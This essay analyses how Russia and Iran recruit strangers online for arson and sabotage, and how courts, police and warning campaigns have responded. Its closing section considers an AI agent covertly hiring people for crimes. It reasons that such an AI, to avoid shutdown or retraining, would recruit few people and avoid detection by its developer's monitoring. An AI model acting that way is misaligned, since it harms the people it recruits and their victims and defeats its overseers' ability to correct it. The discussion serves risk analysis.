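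On present evidence, the fires have not achieved their sponsors' main political aim. The fires may still have delayed some supplies, and aid might have been larger without them.

### Necessity or preference

Russia may tolerate amateurs because it lost more capable spies. Grossfeld notes that it lost the officers expelled from its embassies and others who had worked under cover at its airlines, which can no longer fly to Europe. Grossfeld adds that police caught several of its "illegals", spies living abroad under ordinary civilian identities.

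The professionals were not always much better, though. The officers who poisoned the former double agent Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 failed to kill him and caused the death of a bystander. Trained officers can fail that badly and are a far greater loss, so a service might prefer amateurs for minor jobs even when it has a choice.

The Polish agency's account is better evidence that Russia uses amateurs out of necessity than that it prefers them. It says Russia relied mainly on one-time recruits in 2023, but turned more to complex cells drawn from organised crime in 2024 and 2025. It also says Russia now prefers former soldiers, police officers and Wagner mercenaries, and trains more agents on its own territory. Russia would have less reason to make these changes if it were satisfied with amateurs. But the new recruits are still not intelligence officers, so Russia may want more skilful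 agents while still preferring ones it can disown.

The most likely explanation is that the war and the expulsions pushed Russia into hiring strangers on a large scale, and that low costs encouraged it to continue. Orders or budgets from before 2022 would be the best test, because they could show whether the services had already planned to hire this way while they still had their officers in Europe. Comparing attacks in countries that expelled many officers and countries that expelled few would also help, but Russia seems to leave its friendlier neighbours alone, which would skew the results. If Russian officers return to European embassies in large numbers and the job offers on Telegram continue, that would suggest Russia prefers to hire this way.

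## How courts have dealt with remotely recruited agents

Intelligence services can treat recruits as disposable partly because recruits often do not know which state ordered the job, or whether any state did, and so can tell a court little. This ignorance is also the main legal difficulty in these cases. Unlike ordinary arson, charges of spying or sabotage usually require prosecutors to prove that a state was behind the act and that the defendant had some awareness of it. English courts have treated recruits who knew nothing of any state involvement as ordinary arsonists in one case and as arsonists whose crime had a terrorist connection in another, which can add years to a sentence.

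### What British prosecutors must prove

The *National Security Act 2023* came into force that December, three months before the Leyton fire. These are the offences in it that best fit people hired online:

| Offence | What the person does | What he must know or intend | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage (section 12) | Damages property, data or any other asset | Intends the damage or is reckless about it, and knows or ought reasonably to know that its purpose is prejudicial to the UK; must also meet the foreign power condition | Life |
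| Assisting a foreign intelligence service (section 3) | Anything intended or likely to give material help to its UK-related activities | Intends to help, or knows or ought reasonably to know that he is likely to | 14 years |
| Obtaining a benefit from such a service (section 17) | Takes or keeps money, or agrees to take it | Knows or ought reasonably to know where it comes from | 14 years, or 10 for only agreeing |
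| Preparatory conduct (section 18) | Prepares for sabotage or some kinds of spying, or for acts that endanger life if he also meets the foreign power condition | Intends that he or somebody else will commit them | Life |

A person meets the foreign power condition if he acts for a foreign power, directly or through others, and knows or ought reasonably to know that he is doing so. He also meets it if he intends to benefit a foreign power, in which case prosecutors need not show which one.

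The phrase "having regard to other matters known to them" qualifies the words "ought reasonably to know". The test therefore seems to be what a reasonable person would have concluded from the facts the recruit already had, rather than what he could have found out by asking. A recruit has a better defence if his handler tells him less. Jakeem Rose, who lit the Leyton fire, knew little more than that somebody would pay for it. If he had also known that the parcels were going to Ukraine and the money came from a Russian Telegram account, a jury might have decided that he ought to have worked out the rest.

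Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who independently reviews these laws for the government, worries that the test could catch too many people. SpreadsheetPoint's *UK security laws could criminalize devs* reports that he warned of a risk to "innocent dupes".

Section 17 also exempts reasonable payment for goods or services, provided that supplying them is not itself an offence. This could protect an analyst paid the normal rate to write a fake consultancy's first report from public sources, but not someone paid to commit arson.

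In the Leyton case, Dylan Earl admitted preparatory conduct and Jake Reeves admitted agreeing to accept money from a foreign intelligence service. Both charges concerned the later Mayfair plans, by which time Reeves knew who was paying. Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb accepted that Reeves might have hoped to trick Earl into paying him for the first fire. He still received three years on top of his arson sentence, because the offence is agreeing to take the money.

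The Act's definition of a foreign intelligence service covers anyone whose functions include intelligence work for a foreign power, so a mercenary group like Wagner could count as one. But because Earl and Reeves pleaded guilty, the jury did not have to decide whether Wagner fitted the definition or what a recruit ought to have known.

### Can someone commit terrorism without knowing it?

Nii Mensah, Rose and Ugnius Asmena, who went to the warehouse, were sentenced for aggravated arson, in this case arson while reckless about endangering life. Prosecutors accepted that none of the three had known the purpose of the fire, and that Reeves had not known it at the time. They still asked the judge to find that the crime had a terrorist connection for all of them.

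Under section 69 of the Sentencing Act 2020, an offence has a terrorist connection if it is an act of terrorism, takes place in the course of one or "is committed for the purposes of terrorism". Prosecutors argued that the Leyton fire qualified because it caused serious damage and because the people who commissioned it were pursuing a political cause and wanted to intimidate supporters of Ukraine.

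Reeves's barrister, Mr Blaxland, did not dispute that the fire had a terrorist connection in Earl's case. He argued that the prosecution had to prove a terrorist purpose separately for each man, and that it would be unfair to treat the others as more culpable because of what Earl knew. The others' barristers adopted his argument.

Cheema-Grubb rejected it, reasoning that a crime can be graver than the person committing it realises, according to the Central Criminal Court's remarks. She gave the example of a burglar hired to steal a locked case from a cloakroom, who neither knows nor much cares what is in it. The theft does a little harm if the case holds the attendant's lunch, but it is a much more serious offence if the case holds medicine for a gravely ill person. The burglar took that risk when he agreed to steal the case for the price offered.

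In her second example, which was closer to terrorism, a gang kidnaps a man for money and learns only later that the person who hired them forced him to wear a suicide vest at an election rally. She thought the kidnapping had a terrorist connection all along.

She also relied on the neighbouring section 69A, which the 2023 Act inserted. That section makes an offence more serious if the offender meets the foreign power condition, and so expressly requires that he knew or ought to have known whom he was acting for. Section 69 contains no such words. Blaxland replied that Parliament had to spell out knowledge in section 69A because purpose is an ingredient of terrorism but not of national security offences. The judge answered that section 69A does not apply to offences under the 2023 Act, and that many of those offences contain the foreign power condition anyway.

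Her reading fits the first part of section 69 well, because an act can be terrorism whatever the arsonist believes. The phrase "for the purposes of terrorism" is less clear, because it leaves open whose purposes count. The burglar example supports her point about harm, since the owners of a firm that supplies Ukraine will be equally frightened whether or not the arsonist knew why he was sent.

The judge limited the effect of her ruling. She said the connection mattered to the level of harm, but that a defendant's ignorance of it would reduce how much it counted against him. She called it "moderate further aggravation" for the three men at the scene. She also took care not to count the fire's wider social impact twice.

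But ignorance could reduce only the length of the sentence. All three men received the special sentence for "offenders of particular concern", must serve their whole custodial term for the arson and must keep the police informed of their details for 15 years. Asmena, who stayed in the car, will therefore spend seven years in custody. Roman Lavrynovych, who set three fires in the Starmer case, also got seven years, but he will be released on licence after serving at most two-thirds of his term, or four years and eight months.

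No appeal against the Leyton ruling is publicly known. It is a trial court's decision, so it does not bind other judges. The Court of Appeal may soon consider the same section in a different case. Williamson (2026), in *Palestine Action Prisoners to Appeal 'Terrorist' Sentences*, reports that four Palestine Action activists who damaged drones at an Israeli-owned arms factory have applied to challenge their sentences. They argue that their criminal damage had no terrorist connection. According to Jewish News' *Palestine Action activists who damaged defence firm seek to challenge sentences*, their solicitor says they meant to destroy weapons rather than influence the government or intimidate anyone. They knew why they were acting, so the court could decide their case without addressing people who did not.

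### Why the Starmer fires stayed ordinary arson

The court could not find a terrorist connection because nobody could prove what Lavrynovych's handler, EL, wanted. Lavrynovych's own ignorance would not have prevented that finding under Cheema-Grubb's reasoning. Mr Justice Garnham's remarks, published by the Central Criminal Court, describe Lavrynovych as a pawn for "some unknown cause" and contain no finding about terrorism or a foreign power.

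In the Leyton case, police had caught the organiser, Earl, and his phone and guilty plea established the purpose of the fire for everyone below him. In Lavrynovych's case, the only link above him was an account whose owner police could not identify. Two recruits who know equally little can therefore receive very different sentences because police found the organiser in only one of the cases. That difference is hard to justify by how much each recruit is to blame, although it follows from treating the connection as a question of harm.

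A sabotage charge would have had the same gap, because prosecutors would have had to show that EL was acting for a foreign power before the jury could consider what Lavrynovych ought to have known. They avoided both questions by charging arson and still secured a substantial sentence. Garnham placed the case near the top of a category with a normal range of two to six years, and went above that range.

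### Other countries' laws

| Country | Offence | What prosecutors must show about the recruit | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Sabotage while acting for foreign intelligence (article 130 of the criminal code) | He intended to act for the service, or foresaw that he might be and accepted it | Life |
| Lithuania | Belonging to a terrorist group | He knew he was contributing to the group's crimes | Life |
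| Netherlands | Acting for a foreign power (law in force since May 2025) | He acted intentionally and knew that important national interests could be in danger | 8 years, or 12 if someone dies |
| Israel | Contact with a foreign agent | He knew of the contact and has no reasonable explanation for it | 15 years |

Since Poland raised its penalties in 2023, sabotage for a foreign intelligence service has carried at least ten years in prison. A recruit could be guilty under Polish law if he suspected that Russia was paying him and carried on, but should not be if he never suspected anything. In Britain, he might be convicted even without suspecting, if he ought to have realised from the facts he knew. Polish prosecutors also use lesser charges, as they did against the three Ukrainians convicted in Warsaw in September 2025.

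Lithuania has used terrorism law in both the IKEA fire and parcel cases. European Union law defines terrorism by its aim, such as seriously intimidating a population or destabilising a country, so prosecutors do not have to prove that a state gave the order. They must still prove what each member of a group knew. Vasily Kovacs, the courier who reportedly thought he was carrying massage pillows, would have a complete defence if the court believed him.

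Before 2025, Dutch espionage law mainly protected state secrets. The offence introduced that year also covers passing on information that is not secret, such as where an exile lives, and other acts for a foreign power that put people or vital infrastructure at risk. It can therefore apply to the surveillance jobs common in this kind of recruitment. But prosecutors must still prove a link to a foreign power, which may be one reason they used terrorism charges for the attacks that HAYI claimed in 2026.

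Israel's offence is the easiest to prove against a recruit whose handler openly says he is Iranian, because prosecutors need not show that the recruit passed on a secret or did any damage. The offence therefore suits cases from Iran's campaign, but it would be of little use against someone who really believed he was working for a private detective.

### The British ban of July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Britain designated three groups as threats to national security, according to the government's *First groups designated as threat to national security* (2026). They were Iran's IRGC, HAYI (which the government calls the Islamic Movement of Companions of the Right) and the GRU Volunteer Corps, a Russian force that has absorbed large parts of Wagner. The government acted under the National Security (State Threats) Act 2026, which Parliament had passed weeks earlier.

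Hall had recommended such a power in May 2025. Britain already banned terrorist organisations, including Wagner, but he thought those bans were never designed for parts of a state. Angela Eagle, the minister who presented the order, told the Commons that one cannot ban a state "and suddenly announce that it does not exist", according to the debate record reproduced by Westminster Brief (2026).

Eagle also made the firmest public attribution of HAYI's attacks so far. She said members of the IRGC's Quds Force were behind the group and had "almost certainly" directed its attacks across Europe. American prosecutors had described a less direct link to Tehran, calling HAYI a front for an Iraqi militia that the Quds Force supports. Eagle's statement rests on intelligence that no court has tested. She said the group had claimed seven attacks in Britain. The American complaint also counts seven incidents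 in London, but only by including the Golders Green stabbing and the drone attack that police found no sign of, so her total probably includes them too.

To designate a body, the home secretary must reasonably believe that it has been involved in hostile activity for a foreign power and must consider designation necessary for Britain's safety or interests. It then becomes a crime to support or assist the body for purposes harmful to Britain, or to take money from it. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or ten for agreeing to take money that has not yet arrived. Hall, the Independent Reviewer of State Threat Legislation, expects the offence of agreeing to take money to let police step in before an attack (*Note on Receipt of Information*, 2026).

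Prosecutors gain most from no longer having to prove the body's link to a foreign state in each trial, as the law firm Gherson's *The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 explained* points out. They need only connect the defendant to the body. This matters most for a group like HAYI, since the 2023 Act already covered money from the GRU or the Quds Force. A body can easily replace a front name, but the Home Office's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) say its helpers can be guilty even if the new name is not on the official list.

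The new law does much less about recruits who don't know who is paying them. In a Home Office example, a stranger online offers a man £1,000 to burn down a media station's offices. The stranger does not explain why, but the man has other information suggesting that the money comes from a designated body. He may therefore be guilty under the new law as soon as he agrees, even if police stop him before he acts. He would not be guilty under it without that other information, which most people hired through Telegram or Snapchat seem to lack. The new offences also cannot apply to anything recruits did before the ban, including all of HAYI's attacks that spring.

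### How heavily should courts punish recruits?

Cheema-Grubb said she wanted her sentences to send "a clear and unequivocal signal" to anyone tempted by online offers of money for such crimes. There is a reasonable case for this, because the recruit is usually the only person a court can punish, and a handler who has to offer more money to offset the risk of prison can afford fewer fires. Strict limits on ignorance as an excuse may also discourage people from deliberately not asking who is paying. Lavrynovych never asked EL whose car he was burning, and a court that excused him for that would reward others for not asking.

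However, a longer sentence for helping Russia can deter only people who know they are helping Russia. Someone who thinks he is settling a private quarrel can weigh only the penalty for arson, which in England is already up to life imprisonment. Criminologists have also generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. If that holds for these recruits, more arrests would deter them more than longer sentences would.

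Long sentences can also protect the public by keeping dangerous people in prison. Britain tightened its release rules for terrorists after released prisoners carried out attacks in 2019 and 2020, on the view that such offenders often remain dangerous. In his *Sentencing Bill note on State Threat Offenders* (2025), Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, writes that the same cannot be said, at least yet, of people who commit crimes for foreign states, who may be criminals with no ideology and no connection to violence.

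Mensah and Asmena, both of previous good character, fit that description fairly well apart from the fire. Rose does not, because he had previous convictions for robbery and carrying a blade, and he took a large knife to the warehouse. The judge found that none of the three met the legal test for a dangerous offender, yet they will serve their terms under rules written for terrorists. She did find Earl dangerous, although she thought his lack of strong belief might make him less likely to reoffend. A long sentence followed by years of supervision is easier to justify in his case.

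Age weakens the case for severity further. All six men sentenced over the Leyton plots were under 25, and the judge reduced several of the sentences for immaturity. Courts have been more lenient still with children. English judges must consider a child's welfare, and the main aim of youth justice is to prevent further offending rather than to make an example of the offender. In Chernihiv, Mykhailo S. avoided prison despite a conviction for treason at 17. But leniency may lead recruiters to look for children if they can truthfully tell them that they will not go to prison. Ukrainian handlers have used 11-year-olds in Russia, and Russian handlers have used them in Ukraine, which suggests that neither would hesitate to do so.

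Courts can distinguish recruits who were deceived about the employer from those who were deceived about the job. Petro Pochynok, who ran away when he saw the burning car, and the driver at Leyton were acquitted. Someone who believes he is delivering a parcel should also be acquitted. A person who knowingly sets fire to a building has chosen to commit a serious crime, and his mistake about the employer is a reason to reduce his sentence but does not excuse him.

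Courts could also give more credit to recruits who help to identify others. Garnham counted it in Stanislav Carpiuc's favour that he had given police a largely true account at Luton airport. A recruit who has done one small job and wants to stop faces a harder choice, because going to the police may mean admitting an offence that carries up to 14 years in prison. A heavy penalty could keep him working if he fears prison more than he fears his handler.

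In principle, British law also covers the handlers, because the offences of sabotage and preparatory conduct apply to people of any nationality acting anywhere in the world. Prosecutors could charge whoever wrote as Privet Bot if they could identify him, but they would then have to wait for him to travel to a country willing to extradite him.

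## Warnings, platforms and outreach to young people

Police can rarely arrest handlers who stay in Russia or Iran, so governments also try to reduce the number of people who accept handlers' offers. They can warn people before a handler contacts them, ask them to report the first offer, get the handler's account removed or trace the handler's payments. They can also offer people who have done one small job a safe way to stop.

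### Warnings before the first contact

On 2 September 2025 Germany's criminal police (BKA) and intelligence services launched a campaign called "Don't become a disposable agent!" The police described recruits as people a foreign service has "used" and then "thrown away", according to AM 590 The Answer's *German authorities warn people against becoming 'disposable agents' for Russia*. The BKA said the campaign aimed to persuade social media users not to respond to recruitment approaches and to report them to the authorities.

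When members of parliament asked in May 2026 whether the campaign had worked, the government replied that the campaign had met its goal by attracting public attention. That goal is much easier to meet than either of the original two. The reply, which the Bundestag published, did not include the number of reports, and the government kept the number of recruitment attempts secret, so outsiders cannot work out what share of people reported them.

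The government also said that users cannot recognise a foreign service's account at first glance, but might become suspicious because of the tasks or the secrecy. A request to film a barracks is easier to suspect on those grounds than an advertisement like the one Lavrynovych answered in London, which offered £500 for putting up leaflets.

Israel began its own campaign in July 2025, a month after its 12-day war with Iran. Cyprus Mail's *National advertising blitz urges Israelis not to spy for Iran* (2025) describes two 20-second videos, which show a father eating with his family and a man drinking with friends, each followed by a caption about the money offered for spying. The Jerusalem Post reported that the campaign was called "Easy money, heavy price" and that officials also stressed that serious security offences can carry up to 15 years in prison.

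The Shin Bet later approached rabbis, local politicians and media figures in the ultra-Orthodox community, according to Ynet's *Iran targets Haredi Israelis for spying as Shin Bet launches community campaign*. This made sense because Iran was targeting ultra-Orthodox Jews, many of whom avoid secular media. But Israeli prosecutions kept rising in 2026. Some of the new cases may have started when people followed the advice and reported a recruiter, so the increase does not show that the warnings failed.

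Britain has separate messages for the two kinds of recruit. Since 2021 MI5's protective security arm has run Think Before You Link, which advises people with access to sensitive information to check who is behind an online profile and report suspicious ones to their employer. This advice suits the government employees Dickson Yeo was looking for, but not an unemployed man in a Telegram job group. Police warn people in that position that recruits get caught and aren't paid. After the Starmer trial, Commander Helen Flanagan of the Metropolitan Police said that anonymous accounts offering money for crimes such as arson were "a recurring trend in our casework".

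The police warning that recruits won't be paid is often wrong about small jobs. EL paid Lavrynovych for his earlier work. A recruit who hears the warning and then receives £20 for graffiti may conclude that the police are wrong about the rest too. It would be more accurate to tell people that handlers pay for small jobs to get recruits to do a big one, and often don't pay for the big one.

Any warning about recruitment also tells people that paid work is available. Hidabroot's *Shin Bet Issues Rare Warning After Iran Recruits Israelis Inside Israel* reports that the Shin Bet had found Israelis contacting Iranian handlers themselves and offering to work for money. Publicity about easy money might prompt such offers, but so might Iran's own advertisements.

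Warnings aimed at particular communities can also cast suspicion on them. RUSI recommends directing warnings at recent migrants, diaspora communities and teenagers, because recruiters exploit these groups most. It also wants official guidance that would stop people from blaming attacks on the attackers' nationality. The two recommendations are hard to combine, because anyone who sees a poster in Ukrainian warning against sabotage can infer that the police suspect Ukrainians. The EU has given more than four million Ukrainians temporary protection. Even if all 172 people in ICCT's dataset had been among them, they would have made up fewer than one in 23,000.

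### Ukraine's chatbot and school visits

Ukraine has gone furthest in asking people to report the first offer. The SBU uses a chatbot, "Bust an FSB Agent", to ask them which app the recruiter used, what he wanted attacked, and his phone number or username. According to the Vinnytsia Regional Military Administration, the SBU built it on Telegram because Russian recruiters use that app most. Someone who receives an offer on Telegram can therefore report it without leaving the app.

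By April 2025 the chatbot had received more than 5,000 reports, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "Bust FSB agent" chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025). By February 2026 the total had passed 18,000.

The SBU adviser Olena Semykina thinks simply informing children doesn't work, because they don't follow the news programmes adults watch. In LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026), she describes how SBU and juvenile police officers visited selected schools and universities in every region. They gave talks, showed videos and handed out leaflets with personal phone numbers that pupils could ring at any hour. A few days after a visit in the Ternopil region, a girl told a juvenile police officer that someone had tried to recruit her. Semykina says the report prevented a crime and led to the handler's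 identification.

The agency that ran the programme described this one success. Perepechko writes that, according to juvenile police, about 50 minors had reported approaches by the end of May 2025. At around the same time, the SBU had detained about 175 minors as recruits. Most of the 50 had presumably turned the recruiter down, so the visits may be reaching the children who need them least.

According to InternetUA, the SBU says the most vulnerable are teenagers who face bullying, family conflict, poverty or a lack of adult attention. A talk about Russian intelligence does little to address these problems. Fiennes argues that states, gangs and extremists exploit the same weaknesses in young people, while governments treat the three as separate problems. A youth worker who notices that a 15-year-old is doing jobs for a stranger can step in without knowing whether the jobs are for a drug dealer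 or the IRGC.

Recruiters have also begun to exploit trust in the authorities. Zoria (2026) reports in *Russia is stepping up fake Ukrainian government pages as bait* that Russian intelligence uses these pages to collect data on Ukrainians who subscribe. Semykina says callers posing as SBU officers take elderly people's details from a pharmacy database. One retired soldier still believed after his arrest that he had been working for his own country.

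A campaign that tells people to trust the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) could make it easier for recruiters to pose as SBU officers. The agency's latest campaign warns that the FSB will pose as anyone, including a police officer, to recruit someone (SBU, *'The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor'*, 2026). It gives a freephone number, 1516, that people can call to check a supposed officer's story with the real agency.

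### Removing channels and arresting recruiters

Removing a recruiter's channel hinders him only if he needs it to reach people. Fiennes found that several Telegram channels claiming to be HAYI's appeared after 9 March 2026, and that Telegram had removed them by the end of April. The group's threats and videos then appeared mainly in the channels of Iraqi militias, which already had large audiences. The fake consultancies aimed at American officials also recovered quickly, with similar websites online a month after the seizures of June 2026.

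Grey Zone, the Wagner channel that advertised Privet Bot, would have lost more by being removed because its subscribers had taken years to gather. But according to Telegram, no EU authority had reported it through the official procedure, which would have taken very little effort.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that host public content to act on reports of illegal material, and to tell the police if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, and submit to independent audits. Telegram reported 41 million, but experts cited by RUSI put the real figure at about 75 million. RUSI wants regulators to audit the company's count.

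Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to remove illegal content they learn about and to take active steps against a list of priority offences. When Parliament passed the Act, that list included terrorism and foreign interference but not arson or sabotage. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, has drafted a law against terrorist and other illegal material online, partly to stop recruitment.

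These laws work best against notices like Grey Zone's, which openly invited people to fight Ukraine's supporters. EL's advertisement for someone to put up leaflets may not have been illegal, and he made his more serious offers in private messages. To catch those offers, a platform would have to scan the conversations of millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

RUSI makes the narrower proposal that platforms give police data such as IP addresses, device identifiers and linked wallets, on lawful request and, where appropriate, on their own initiative. Telegram said in September 2024 that it would hand over suspects' phone numbers and IP addresses in response to valid legal requests. If a handler is in Moscow and uses a Russian phone, those details may reveal little more than the country he is in.

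Police can do more about recruiters who live in Europe. GRIMM, Europol's Swedish-led task force on violence-as-a-service, began work in April 2025. That December Europol announced 193 arrests in the first six months: 63 people who had carried out or planned violence, 40 enablers, 84 recruiters and six instigators. Nearly half were recruiters or instigators, whom police hardly ever catch in the Russian cases. But the task force deals largely with gang violence. It could deprive Iran of intermediaries like those in Foxtrot, but it would struggle to reach someone like EL, who apparently worked from Russia and hired Lavrynovych without an intermediary.

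### Detecting the first payment

Tracing payments could help most after the small first task, because the fee for that task may be the only payment investigators ever see, and it comes while there is still time to prevent an arson. In the Starmer case, investigators would have had months to act, but Earl set up the Leyton fire only four days after his first task.

RUSI describes a "speed gap" because money moves in minutes, while requests for help from another country's police take longer. It proposes faster procedures for freezing cryptocurrency wallets and wants financial analysts involved from the start of an investigation. It also wants blockchain analysis companies to share suspicious patterns with police and each other. Europol already runs a partnership between banks and investigators, and new EU rules allow private firms to exchange more information, but RUSI found that member states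 use these powers unevenly.

The shops and informal dealers that change cryptocurrency into cash are harder to watch. Investigators have to visit each one to record which wallets it uses, and the owner can switch to a new wallet with a few clicks. Poland reportedly has more than 200 of these exchange desks, and a participant in RUSI's workshop said investigators had identified 15 on a single street in Toronto. RUSI wants the authorities to enforce customer checks and require wallet addresses that auditors can follow. It also suggests putting warnings at the desks, which would reach people like Laken Pavan, the Canadian teenager who had to travel to Poland to cash his Bitcoin. Recruits would see these warnings after a first job but perhaps before they take on a more serious one.

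Searching for suspicious payments without a lead would flag many innocent people. Suppose exchanges handle a million small transfers a month, 20 of them to recruits, and a warning system catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 18 transfers to recruits and about 10,000 others, some of them from relatives sending money to refugees. Starting from a wallet that has already paid a known saboteur is much more precise, but police usually discover such a wallet only after an arrest.

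### A way out after the first task

A recruit who comes forward early could give police that wallet address before any fire is set, but he has little reason to do so if he expects to be charged with working for a foreign state.

Under German law, a court may reduce the sentence for working for a foreign intelligence service, or impose none, if the agent voluntarily stops and tells the authorities what he knows. This applies to the spying offence, so he could still be punished for a fire he had already set. The press release that launched the German campaign mentions the possible ten-year sentence but not this provision, although a frightened recruit would need to know about both.

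Ukraine's exemption is more generous but ends sooner. A citizen who has accepted an assignment from a foreign state avoids liability for treason if he has done nothing to carry it out and reports it voluntarily. Someone who has already photographed a railway station for $20 would seem not to qualify. The SBU likewise urges people to report an approach before they commit any crime.

A better rule for early recruits would cover minor first jobs and require the person to hand over his messages and payment details. Some people might do a job, keep the money and then report it, but this would do the state little harm if the job was putting up a few posters. RUSI also suggests rewards for reporting recruitment attempts. Those would need more care because people invent information for money. Israeli brothers, for example, are suspected of selling Iran the names of imaginary Mossad agents.

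### What the results show

Ukraine publishes the most figures. The incident figures come from the Security Service of Ukraine's annual report, *Звіт про діяльність СБУ 2025* (2026), and from police counts in Babel's *Over 30 terrorist attacks and 11 poisonings of military personnel* (2026). The Institute of Mass Information, a Ukrainian media organisation, reported the earlier share of minors.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
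|---|---|---|
| Reports to the chatbot since its launch | Over 5,000 by April 2025 | Over 18,000 by February 2026 |
| Sabotage and terrorist incidents, SBU count | About 660 in 2024 | 870 in 2025 |
| Terrorist acts through recruits, police count | 9 in 2024 | 61 in 2025 |
| Minors among known recruits | 22% in April 2025 | 26.4% in November 2026 |

The figure of 660 is an estimate based on the SBU's statement that incidents rose by almost a third. Reports and attacks increased together, so the chatbot did not visibly reduce the threat in its first full year. But Russia decides how many offers to send, and more people might have accepted them without the warnings. By August 2026, police had registered 31 terrorist acts that year and prevented another 14. At that pace, the yearly total would be about 50, or about 70 including prevented attacks, so it is unclear whether such attacks have declined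 since 2025.

The number of reports is even less useful for estimating how many recruitments the chatbot prevented. The chatbot received 13,398 reports in 2025. It directly prevented about 134 recruitments if one in a hundred of the people who sent them would otherwise have taken the job, or about 13 if one in a thousand would have. People who report a recruiter are probably among the least likely to work for him, although their reports may lead police to others he has contacted.

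According to the introduction to the Euromaidan Press article, the chatbot helped the authorities detain more than 600 people. But Semykina, whom the article quotes, said only that Ukraine had detained that many in a year and a half. The SBU also says it stopped 262 attacks in 2025 while they were being prepared, but that total does not show how many investigations began with a report from the public.

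A proper evaluation would measure how many people receive offers, how many accept and how many go on to a second task. School visits would be a good place to start because officers already visit only some schools. If they chose the schools at random, researchers could compare the number of recruits from visited and unvisited schools. Ukraine identifies roughly 125 recruited minors a year. If officers visited half the schools and this halved recruitment there, about 31 recruits a year would come from the visited schools and 62 from the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If the visits cut recruitment by only a fifth, the numbers would be 50 and 62, and researchers would need several years of data to be confident that the difference was real.

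Researchers could find out sooner whether warnings work by tracking what handlers offer to pay. If warnings made people harder to recruit, handlers would probably have to offer more for the same job or pay part of the fee in advance, and researchers could see some of these changes in public Telegram channels.

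## What the record implies for people recruited and directed by an AI

Accounts with invented names sent the messages that hired Earl, Lavrynovych and Vlad, the Ukrainian teenager who travelled to Rivne with a bomb. A computer program could have written those messages, which is why these cases interest people who study AI safety. They worry that an AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend could hire people online to do physical work that it can't do itself. If so, the closest precedent may be the way states have hired strangers since 2022.

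Krook (2026), a legal scholar, argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) can already commit physical crimes through workers on sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. The workers need not know they are taking part in a crime. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime in pursuing it. In another, the user orders the crime and a team of agents finds people to carry it out. Only the agent in the first scenario has departed from what its user wanted. Evidence that people use agents to commit crimes therefore does not show that an AI has recruited anyone for its own purposes.

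### What the claim takes for granted

| Premise | Cases that support it | Cases that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The recruit need never see the handler | Earl, Lavrynovych, Vlad | Bardadim's meeting in Warsaw, Maman's trips to Iran |
| The recruit need not know the employer | The men who burned the Leyton warehouse, the Russian teenagers, Dickson Yeo's report writers | Kovacs, who carried the parcels because he trusted an old friend |
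| Tasks and proof can pass as text and images | The live stream from Leyton, the film of the IKEA fire | The boys in Novosibirsk who faked a burning warplane |
| The handler can pay remotely | Pavan's Bitcoin, the 14-year-old Israeli's digital wallets | Bardadim's BMW, the couriers who carried cash across borders |

The premise about the unseen handler has the strongest support. Privet Bot even greeted the fictional Estonian persona OCCRP created with automatic menus, so whoever ran the account had already automated part of the recruiter's job in 2024.

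Recruits can also work for an employer they would be expected to avoid. Several Israelis knew they were working for Iran, so some people would probably work knowingly for an AI if it paid.

Proof that a job was done is a weaker point for an AI handler. An AI could check a film more quickly than EL did, but recruits can now use AI to fake one. A promise of payment kept Lavrynovych working for a while, but only after EL had paid him for smaller jobs. An AI would need some money to do the same.

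If all four premises hold, a distant stranger can get someone to burn a warehouse. The premises don't establish whether an AI would want to do this, or whether it could get money and accounts without anyone noticing.

### What an AI would change, and what it would not

The largest saving would be in the handler's time, which made up £1,250 of the £2,250 cost of a completed job in the invented example. If an AI did the handler's work for almost nothing, the cost would fall to little more than the £1,000 fee.

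An AI could also keep up relationships with hundreds of recruits at once and remember what each had refused. A person with other work to do would struggle to find the time. Yeo had to read more than 400 CVs, and EL spent seven months on Lavrynovych. An AI would write good English, Hebrew or Ukrainian, whereas stilted posts helped to give Direct Action away. Fluency is a smaller advantage than it sounds, though, because Earl managed to work for a Russian-speaking handler with Google Translate.

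An AI would recruit the same kind of people that human handlers do. A better-written message from a handler would not have stopped Jakeem Rose from dropping a knife with his DNA on it. Cameras would still film the recruits, and their phones would still hold the instructions. A cryptocurrency payment from an AI would appear on the same public ledger as one from the GRU.

More conversations would also mean more informers, and one informer was enough to expose al-Saadi. If one person in a hundred reports an approach to the police, a handler who writes to ten people has about a 10% chance of being reported at least once. For an AI that writes to 500, the chance is over 99%.

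### What a state has that an AI may lack

Russia can pay for failures out of a state budget. An AI starts with no money of its own, so it would have to earn some, steal it or divert money a user had given it. Any of these could expose it before it hired anyone. But the sums need not be large, since many of the small first tasks cost less than a restaurant meal.

Like a handler in Russia, an AI can't be arrested. But it runs on somebody's computers, and a company can search its own records of what its model has written. British detectives could read Privet Bot's messages to Earl only once they had his phone, whereas a company that monitored its model well might see the equivalent messages before an attack.

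The most important difference is that an AI has more to lose from discovery than a state does. Poland could close a Russian consulate after the railway explosion, but it could not shut down the GRU. A company that found its model hiring saboteurs could switch it off, retrain it and look for the same behaviour in every other copy. An AI might therefore be shut down or retrained because one recruit went to the police, whereas a state would lose only that recruit. An AI that understood this would have reason to hire few people, choose them carefully and avoid crimes that police investigate hard, which is almost the opposite of what Russia and Iran have done.

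Even a botched arson can be useful to a state, but a failed task might be of no use to an AI. For example, an AI that recruited someone to move a machine from one building to another would gain nothing if the recruit dropped it.

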